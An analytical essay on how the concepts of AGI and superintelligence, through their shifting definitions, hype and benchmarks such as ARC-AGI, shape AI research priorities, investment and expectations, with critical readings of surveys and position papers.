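# How talk of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence shapes AI research priorities and expectations

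## What the terms mean, and how expectations can steer a field

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for artificial intelligence that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive domains. Many AI companies, investors and governments use the two terms to describe a path from today's systems to AGI and then to superintelligence. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have all said they intend to build AGI.

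Sociologists who study technology have argued for some thirty years that a widely shared description of the future changes what people do in the present. If they are right about AI, the predicted path to AGI and superintelligence leads researchers to choose problems that lie on it, investors to fund progress along it, and governments to write policy for machines that nobody has built. It is hard to tell how much of this the talk causes, because advances in AI, companies' hopes of profit and competition between states would each have drawn people and money to the field even if nobody had coined either term.

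### Definitions of AGI

The earliest known definition of AGI appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper for a conference on molecular manufacturing. Gubrud argued that fully automated production would make peace between equally strong states unstable, since each would fear that the other could build an arsenal first. He defined AGI as machines that equal or outdo the human brain in complexity and speed, that can pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace a person in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples were running a mine, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The machines did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He worried about them replacing people because people get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight, which he thought had slowed the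 Cold War arms race.

The term reached AI researchers separately in the early 2000s, when Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a title for a book about machines with broad rather than specialised abilities. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007, and a small research community adopted the name. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a 2012–2013 survey of experts, still described the people who used the label as "a small minority". For most AI researchers at that time, general intelligence was a guiding idea in the background.

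Legg also tried to make the idea exact. With Marcus Hutter he defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, so simple environments count more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute K in general, so no real system can be given an exact score. The formula can rank two agents, but it sets no threshold at which AGI begins.

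OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists this definition with several others. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares it with Google DeepMind's definition, which is AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The two definitions sound alike, and the large difference between them is hard to see without an example.

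A hypothetical system keeps accounts, writes software, drafts contracts, answers customers and does a few hundred other jobs better than the people who now hold them, working for weeks at a time without supervision. Together these jobs make up 60 per cent of all paid work by value. The system is useless at any other job, such as getting a flooded mine running again, because it cannot learn a new trade unless its makers retrain it.

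| Definition | What a system must do | Does the imagined system count as AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Take a person's place in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | No. The flooded mine is enough to rule it out. |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Outperform humans, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | Yes. It does 60 per cent of paid work by value, and does it better. |
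| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Match humans at most cognitive tasks | Unclear. It depends on how one lists the tasks, and on whether learning a new trade is one of them. |

Müller and Bostrom ran into the same trouble with a definition of their own. They asked their experts about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and conceded afterwards that they should have specified "most". Most professions on a list of professions is one thing, and the professions in which most people work is another. The imagined system could pass on the second count and fail on the first. (One expert wrote back that he could not say what a typical human was.)

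Older criteria were no more precise. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. A later proposal, the "coffee test", asks whether a machine can walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. The imagined system would fail that test too, because it has no body. François Chollet, an AI researcher, would reject the system for a different reason. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills because, he argues, a developer can make a system perform well at any known task by giving it enough data.

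A claim such as "AGI will arrive by 2030" has no definite meaning until the speaker defines AGI, and the speakers with the largest audiences have usually written their own definitions. Fletcher and Khan call the companies' definitions political instruments, because the choice of wording affects what outsiders measure and which problems a company can put off. That seems right, though it does not show that the companies chose the wording for that purpose. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote AGI into their contract, which gave the definition direct legal consequences. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to replace the single threshold with five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and placed the chatbots of the day on the lowest, while other people were already saying that AGI had arrived.

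### From AGI to superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that people care about. The idea that superintelligence comes next after AGI rests on an argument older than both terms, not on this definition.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design machines better than people do, and those machines would design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first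 ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Some quotations omit this condition, including one in Gizmodo that ends in an ellipsis just before it. The mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and those systems then do more of the research.

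The argument needs a premise that Good did not spell out. Chalmers supplied it in *The Singularity*, his 2010 philosophical reconstruction of the argument, and named it the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without this premise, machines could keep improving themselves without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent, on whatever scale one likes. After fifty generations, intelligence has grown about 117-fold. Now suppose the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. However many generations follow, intelligence never rises much more than 21 per cent above the starting point.

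Chalmers defended the argument but thought that doubting proportionality was perhaps the most promising way to resist it. Returns may diminish, as in the second case. There may be a ceiling on intelligence, or greater intelligence may not bring greater skill at design. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions" and that the defences by Chalmers and Bostrom fail to support it. Good's reasoning also does not specify how long each generation takes. If every new generation had to wait for new chip factories, fifty generations could take a century. Chalmers allowed centuries for the whole sequence, although he expected the step from somewhat superhuman to vastly superhuman AI to take decades or years.

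The experts whom Müller and Bostrom polled leaned the same way. Assuming machines had reached human level at most professions, their median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. The 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors gave 5 and 50 per cent, while attendees of the AGI conferences gave 15 and 90 per cent. The poll is now only of historical interest as a forecast, and just 170 of the 549 people invited replied, but it is suggestive that the people who had gathered under the AGI label were the most confident that machines would go on to greatly surpass humans.

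How urgent AGI seems depends on whether one accepts Good's sequence. If the sequence is wrong, AGI is a very valuable technology that several firms will sell, but if it is right, whoever builds AGI first may also get everything that comes after, including a lead that nobody can close. Gubrud had read the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's version of the argument and included it in his warning about rival states.

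### How a promise becomes a task

The sociology of expectations is the study of how shared claims about a technology's future affect current work on it. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente surveyed the field in a 2006 article, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. They argue that shared expectations coordinate people who may never have met, because researchers can use them to judge what funders are likely to support, and suppliers can use them to judge what customers will want to buy.

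Van Lente and Arie Rip had described the main mechanism in 1998. It has become known as the promise-requirement cycle, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody makes a promise: a technology can reach such-and-such a level.
2. Other people accept the promise and put it on their agendas. It stops being one group's opinion and becomes something that a funding body or a company's board must have a view on.
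3. The promise turns into a requirement. If the thing is possible and competitors are working on it, a manager who ignores it has to explain why. Engineers break the goal into specifications and ask who will meet each one.
4. Sponsors set up a protected space, with money and some tolerance of failure, in which people work on the specifications.
5. Results come in. Successes support a larger promise. Failures usually lead people to revise a specification or ask for more effort, and much less often to give up the goal.

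Moore's law is the classic case of expectations steering a field. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling about every year, and he predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years. No law of physics requires either rate. At first, Moore's law was only an extrapolation from a handful of data points.

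From the early 1990s the American chip industry turned Moore's law into a plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association published technology roadmaps, national ones at first and international ones from the end of the decade. It took the expected pace of progress as given and worked out how narrow the lines on the silicon, how thin the insulating layers and how rare the defects would have to be in each future year. Tables listed these values, with red for any that nobody yet knew how to manufacture, and engineers called a solid stretch of red the "red brick wall". Each red cell marked a problem that somebody was now expected to solve. Equipment makers invested in the missing machines because they expected chipmakers to need them in a given year, and chipmakers planned their factories for that year because they expected the machines to be ready. Moore came to describe his law as a self-fulfilling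 prophecy.

Companies would have kept shrinking transistors even without the prophecy, because smaller ones were cheaper and faster. The roadmap plausibly helped coordinate the timing, so that dozens of firms arrived at the same point at about the same time. But an expectation that concentrates effort on a goal does not make the goal achievable. By 2016, when the last international roadmap in the series came out, each further step had become so difficult and expensive that few companies still tried to keep up.

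The third step of the cycle is much harder to carry out for AGI than for Moore's law, because nobody agrees on what to count in place of components. Adams, Arel and colleagues, including Goertzel, tried in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), which published the results of their discussions about an AGI roadmap and adopted what they called a pragmatic goal for measuring progress. But a promise can also become a requirement without any measure. Good began the abstract of his 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," which, if true, already makes building the machine a duty.

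Moore's law in its roadmap years was a performative claim, one that helps to bring about, or prevent, what it describes. In the sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 example, depositors believe a rumour that a sound bank will fail, withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail. Preventive claims are less famous but matter as much here. Gubrud described a runaway arms race in the hope that governments would agree on arms control before it could start. If they had, his paper would have succeeded by making its own forecast false. A claim's effect on people is therefore a separate question from its truth, and showing that executives gain from predicting AGI does not show that the prediction is wrong.

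Expectations of this kind are mostly about what a technology will do and when. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use a broader concept, the sociotechnical imaginary, which they defined in 2015 as a community's shared vision of a desirable future, stabilised by institutions and acted out in public, including the social order that science and technology are supposed to make possible. They developed the idea in 2009 by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible keeper of a dangerous technology, while in South Korea nuclear power stood for national development. The two countries' policies differed even though the engineering was much the same. OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is also an imaginary in this sense, since it describes a good future and implies who will bring it about.

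### The "deep hype" account of AGI

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) applies these ideas to AGI in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. He describes ordinary hype as forming around a product or breakthrough, persuading investors that they have little time left to invest, and often ending in disappointment. Deep hype is overpromising on a longer timescale. Its promoters promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified date, so hardly anyone can check the promise now, and money and attention do not run out as they do with ordinary hype.

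Open questions sustain the promise of AGI, and Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine. Four concern the technology: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will come and what it is worth. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, the balance between states, human survival and ethics. Each question leaves room for what he calls a sociotechnical fiction, an imagined thing that people with scientific standing present as if it were already half real, so that the audience does not recognize it as fiction. The fiction makes the unknown easy to picture. Investors and journalists respond, and their response makes the next, larger fiction more believable. Venture capitalists play a special part because they bet on things that do not exist yet and have reason to encourage founders to overpromise. Vagueness also helps, because a promoter of AGI can move from promising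 cures for diseases to promising new energy sources without retracting anything, whereas a narrowly defined product has difficulty recovering from failure.

This is a good description of how the talk keeps going, but it is much weaker as an account of cause. The evidence is a set of quotations from prominent people. Belsunces Gonçalves does not compare them with a technology that drew similar money without such talk, a company that stayed silent, or periods before and after the talk. He suggests that predicted dates for AGI often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure, but does not compare those dates with the timing of funding rounds.

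The dates he quotes also fit badly with his claim that the predicted arrival of AGI always recedes. In 2011 Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, seventeen years ahead. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said it would begin to happen in 2030, five years ahead. Two loose forecasts from two people are weak evidence, but if the date always receded, it would still have been seventeen years away. Müller and Bostrom noted that older predictions did recede, tending to cluster around twenty-five years from whenever somebody asked. He is right, though, that many of the forecasts are so hedged that no outcome could refute them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later.

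Some of the history is wrong in ways that affect the argument. Belsunces Gonçalves credits Goertzel and Pennachin with coining the term in 2007, and treats Goertzel's politics as evidence that AGI grew out of a libertarian programme. But Gubrud had defined the term ten years earlier, and in the same paper urged states to give up some of their sovereignty for the sake of arms control. Belsunces Gonçalves also places the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" six days after Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate, but the letter is dated 22 March 2023 and the hearing took place on 16 May. The order matters because the claim is about what set off a wave of press coverage.

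Belsunces Gonçalves builds on the claim, taken from a group of critics of current methods, that AGI is "not technically feasible". If that is right, something other than feasibility must explain why the promise of AGI has succeeded. Fletcher and Khan, who are not enthusiasts, report that by 2026 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was comparing her company's model with its best software engineers. This is a company's judgement of its own product in one trade, but investors could reasonably treat a promise that keeps being partly fulfilled differently from one that never is.

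### What would have happened without the talk?

The test for every alleged effect of AGI talk is whether researchers, investors, voters and governments would have acted differently if the same research had been possible but nobody had ever spoken of AGI or superintelligence. According to three rival explanations, they would have acted much the same.

The simplest explanation is that people study, fund and regulate AI because the systems keep getting better at things that matter, and talk of AGI and superintelligence follows those results. Another is commercial incentive. Companies spend on AI because they expect customers to pay for it, and they would do so even if it had a less exciting name. The third is rivalry between states, which have long funded technologies that a competitor might turn into military or economic power.

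Talk of AGI was evidently not enough by itself to attract large investment. The term was in print by 1997 and a research community had formed around it by 2007, but in 2012 that community was still a small minority with little money. Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI came in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT had shown millions of people what a language model could do. The talk may still have been necessary, because OpenAI had recruited and raised money on its promise of AGI for years before it had that product.

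Comparisons would be better evidence. If two companies have similar systems and similar customers, but only one speaks of superintelligence, capability and profit would not easily explain why investors value them differently. If commercial motives drive spending, it should follow expected revenue. That would not easily explain why a firm gives scarce computing power to a problem that no customer has and that will arise only if superintelligence arrives. If state rivalry drives a government's spending, it should follow what the government's competitor does, whatever words its officials use. A policy that makes sense only if Good's sequence is right, such as a plan to reach superintelligence first because the winner keeps the lead permanently, suggests that the talk influenced the policy.

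These causes are hard to separate from talk of AGI. Progress in capability depends on compute, the processing power used to train and run models, and companies may have raised the money for it by talking about AGI. If so, the talk helped cause the progress that seems to account for the talk's apparent effects. Rivalry can also begin with a claim about the future. The race framing describes AI development as a contest that one company or country must win, and officials who believe it will create the race. Progress also gives executives more reason to talk about AGI.

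The clearest evidence comes from cases that isolate the effect of the word "AGI" itself. One example is a survey that asks half its respondents about AGI and the other half about the same abilities without the name. Another is a contract that gives one party new rights when AGI arrives, because someone has to decide whether the word applies.

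## How the goal of general intelligence shapes what researchers study and measure

Few AI researchers work on AGI directly. They work on smaller problems, such as getting a model to remember what it did an hour ago, and show that a method works by reporting its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring answers. A goal as distant as AGI therefore affects everyday research mostly through the choice of benchmarks. If people who want AGI choose the benchmarks, and other researchers need good scores to publish papers, find jobs or get computing time, those researchers may end up working towards AGI whether or not they care about it.

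### From a goal to a benchmark

Benchmarks shaped research long before AGI was a respectable subject. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009, became the basis of an annual contest in which programs sorted pictures into a thousand categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet achieved an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for its nearest rival. Within a few years most computer-vision researchers had switched to neural networks, and they did so quickly because they all accepted the contest's scores as a measure of progress. This was an example of the promise-requirement cycle, and it started without anyone promising AGI.

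In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Bernard Koch and colleagues examined which datasets machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. They found that researchers working on the same kind of task increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets, and that the field as a whole relied on datasets from a small number of elite institutions. The findings support the claim that benchmarks attract research, but the study covers machine learning in general and does not show what the AGI goal adds to that effect.

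In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued against treating such scores as measures of general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. People who build benchmarks, like people who run real museums, have to choose what to include. ImageNet contains a selection of photographs, and GLUE, a 2018 benchmark, contains nine English-language tasks. Other researchers then cited high scores as progress in visual or language understanding. No finite list of tasks can support a claim about all tasks, so Raji and colleagues accept narrow tests but want researchers to claim only what those tests can support.

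François Chollet tried to get round this by testing how fast a system learns something unfamiliar instead of how much it can already do. His ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that people find easy and machines find hard. He and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop started ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that calls itself "The North Star to AGI" and aims to use benchmarks to guide researchers, companies and regulators towards AGI. Its 2025 competition offered more than $1 million. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition drew 1,455 teams, 15,154 entries and 90 papers, nearly twice as many papers as the year before. ARC Prize says that five leading AI companies sponsor the third benchmark in the series.

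Here we can trace the steps from a goal to a test to papers, but the goal of AGI explains some steps better than others. Chollet's definition of AGI explains why the test consists of strange little puzzles rather than practical tasks such as preparing tax returns. It is much less clear that the goal explains why 1,455 teams took part, because a million dollars and an enjoyable puzzle would attract programmers even if the contest had no connection to AGI.

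### Six traps

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case against AGI as a research goal. Its sixteen authors work at universities, non-profits and companies, including Google, and presented it at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They use "north-star goal" to mean a single aim that guides the whole field. They describe six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals, and claim that talk of AGI makes each one worse. It is a position paper with no new data, so it relies on other people's studies and the authors' own reasoning.

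People fall into an illusion of consensus when they use the same word and assume they mean the same thing by it. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) gives an example from an interview about AGI between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. The definition of AGI began as doing "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer — but better", narrowed to "extraordinarily capable" systems, widened to almost any cognitive task, and ended as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that the last definition would include a pocket calculator.

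The position paper documents the disagreement over definitions, but it does not show that researchers are fooled by it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from a survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. The survey asked whether AGI is inevitable and deliberately left the term undefined. Fifty-one per cent agreed and 24 per cent disagreed, so three in four took a side on a claim whose meaning each had to supply. The trap also exists outside AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that people use "privacy" and "fairness" in incompatible ways too.

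The second charge is that the goal of AGI makes bad science worse. If researchers never say what result would count against a hypothesis, they can later count almost any result in its favour. One of the paper's examples is a 2022 study, with "Towards artificial general intelligence" in its title, that credited a model with "imagination" because it could link particular objects to a wider visual context. Salvaggio compares this with treating a bridge's ability to bear weight as evidence that it understands gravity, when it shows only that the engineering succeeded. The paper cites a good deal of research on weak methods in machine learning, such as presenting exploratory experiments as tests of a hypothesis. These weaknesses are common across the field. The inference that AGI aggravates them is plausible, but checking it would require comparing papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that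 do not.

Presuming value-neutrality means presenting a goal as technical when it contains choices about what matters. A purely conceptual argument supports this charge. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence", a formula in which an environment counts for 1/1,024 as much as another if the shortest program that describes it is ten bits longer. Legg and Hutter based this weighting on a formal version of Occam's razor, but it is still a choice. Someone who wanted to know whether a machine could run a hospital ward would be unlikely to give complicated environments so little weight. The same objection applies to IQ tests, as the paper notes.

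Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "goal lottery" for cases in which luck or incentives, rather than merit, decide which goals researchers adopt. Their historical evidence is good. Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations in parallel were available. For decades before that, most of the field had neglected neural networks while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. But this history isn't evidence against AGI in particular, since hardly any respectable researchers mentioned AGI during that period. The paper's more recent example is benchmark-chasing, in which researchers pursue top scores because these bring money and reputation, although a high score often predicts poorly how a system will perform in real use.

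Of the six traps, generality debt is the most closely tied to AGI. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. People incur generality debt when they put off a decision because a general system will supposedly handle it. Salvaggio mentions experts who accept growing energy use now in the hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis. Researchers can similarly put off deciding what their system is for. The paper lists eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, from handling many tasks to coping with data unlike the training data, and cites Paolo and colleagues (2024), who note that most papers do not define generality even when their argument depends on it. Still, a company can sell a general-purpose chatbot and let customers decide how to use it without mentioning AGI.

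The last trap, normalized exclusion, is that people whom AI affects, and experts from other disciplines, have little say in what researchers aim for. Labour unions, for instance, contribute little to discussions of AGI, although most definitions concern the replacement of labour. The paper's most concrete evidence is about something else: image-recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas, a fault that users could still find more than eight years after it first became public. This is strong evidence that excluding people makes products worse. But photo labelling is about as narrow as AI gets, and giving up AGI as a goal would not have fixed it. (The paper also blames the concentration of computing power in a few companies.)

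The traps are real, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues document several of them well, but the claim that AGI makes each one worse rests mainly on argument. An earlier study suggests caution about that claim. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. Researchers mostly justified their work by performance, generalisation and efficiency. Fifteen per cent of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm. All the papers predate AGI becoming a common topic in the field, so researchers were neglecting social goals even without a focus on AGI. The neglect may have got worse since then. Repeating the study on recent papers, and separating those that mention AGI from those that don't, could help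 show whether AGI is connected to it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state highly specific goals, so that others can judge whether they are worthwhile and whether anyone has met them. The field should pursue many goals by many routes, which would mean spreading computing power over different approaches instead of putting most of it into AGI. It should also involve more people in setting goals, including users, experts from other fields and the workers who label the training data. If the field insists on one overarching aim, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". That aim is decent but too vague to meet their first recommendation, because almost every developer of AGI would claim to share it.

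### What researchers say they want

The goal of AGI can shape benchmarks, and through them research agendas, even if most researchers do not believe in it, and apparently most do not put it first. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI 2025). Two-thirds of respondents gave a university as their main affiliation, 19 per cent worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. Of those who answered on AGI, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Asked to choose between two priorities, 77 per cent favoured designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 per cent favoured pursuing AGI directly.

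The sample is small and partly self-selected. Respondents could skip topics, and just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on robots and other AI with a body. The AGI percentages therefore probably rest on fewer than 475 people. The respondents also seem to have had considerable confidence in older methods. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62 per cent estimated that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Researchers at a company that trains large language models might well have answered differently.

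Progress since then has shown that existing methods were not close to exhausted in early 2025, which weakens the 76 per cent finding as a guide to what current methods can do. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when ARC Prize released it in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent under the benchmark's standard conditions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

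It is harder to say whether the 76 per cent were wrong about AGI, because the question did not specify what counts as a current approach. OpenAI attributes Astra to pre-training (learning from huge amounts of data), reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and alignment work. A respondent who took "scaling up" to mean making the same language model bigger could argue that much of the gain came from other sources. AGI by a demanding definition has also still not arrived. The survey shows what some researchers thought in early 2025, and it would be useful to ask them again.

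The 77 per cent finding has a different weakness, because the two options do not exclude each other. A developer could aim directly at AGI and also promise an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. Still, if AGI were the field's common goal, more than 23 per cent would probably have chosen it. O'Donovan and colleagues' findings from a larger sample are consistent with this. Most of their respondents thought that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and support for government funding was clearest for healthcare and education and much weaker for military AI. However, more than three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and only about 5 per cent of those invited completed the survey.

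The same survey suggests that belief in AGI may go with different priorities. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Of this group, 2 per cent named hype as their main worry, compared with 10 per cent of those who did not think AGI inevitable. The survey doesn't show whether believing in AGI makes people impatient, or whether people who are already enthusiastic about AI both want speed and expect AGI.

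### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much can depend on the details of a test. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then win. ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public to play, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished. A system scores well if it completes levels in about as few actions as people need. Humans can solve every game, but some people don't solve them all, and OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

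To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that passes it each new screen, sends back its moves and controls what information it keeps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed the poor results of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", which means summarising a long history to make room.

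ARC Prize itself tested Astra both ways. It called the neutral version the Standard harness and the version with OpenAI's memory features the Provider Adapter.

| Model and games | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games, high reasoning effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
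| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games, reasoning effort set to none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's announcement said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9 per cent. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes how many reports then compared this number with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same mistake. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large jump within one generation of models. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level, so other companies' models can also depend heavily on the software around them for their results.

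ARC Prize now publishes two scores for Astra, and which one better measures its intelligence depends on whether memory counts as part of the system being tested. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defends its Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because a future AGI should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI can answer that nobody made the human players forget their reasoning after each move, and that its customers use the models with memory switched on. Both positions are reasonable, and running the games again would not settle the disagreement.

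ARC Prize also refused to call Astra AGI, even though the model, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. It had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. But it had also expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and it acknowledges that Astra has overtaken them on that measure.

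The same model's results on other tests were less impressive. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis bases on many benchmarks. This was the same score as the model it replaced and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The next day Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index with harder tasks and more private test sets, which it says are meant to prevent gaming.

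The case partly supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who in 2025 doubted whether the benefits of the ARC benchmarks outweighed the chasing of scores under intense media attention. TNW's account of the launch adds evidence for their concern. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five numbers had changed after publication, mostly in Astra's favour. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called this "benchmaxxing", which means re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and a specialist at another company said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. But the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark did the most to restrain the claim of AGI.

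OpenAI already used retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, where customers want a model to keep track of long jobs. Commercial demand can explain why OpenAI built these features. The goal of AGI better explains why a score on 2D puzzle games became international news and what researchers will probably work on next. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for people and impossible for AI. By that definition, ARC Prize has to replace each benchmark that a model masters with a new one built from tasks that models still do badly. It is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

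### Would a better definition help?

Defenders of AGI as a goal can argue that a distant common aim gives scattered researchers a reason to work on compatible problems. RoboCup, a robot football tournament that began in the 1990s, has the official aim of beating the human World Cup champions by 2050. AAAI's panel credits it with new experiments and theories on how groups of machines learn and make decisions in real time. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not reject unifying goals in principle, and mention the climate crisis as a case that may require one. But while it will be easy to tell whether robots have won a football match, someone has to define what would count as AGI before researchers can tell whether they have achieved it.

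*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system's performance on a five-level scale and separately rates the range of tasks it covers. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" means the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, goes further and gives each system a score. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides cognition into ten areas taken from a standard psychological theory of human abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the score. GPT-4 got 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60, with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories.

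Both proposals make honest science easier, because a claim that a system is at the 90th percentile, or has reached 57 per cent, can turn out to be false. They also reduce the illusion of consensus, at least among people who say which definition they are using. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and concede they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they doubt that careful definitions can compete with what the term already means to the public.

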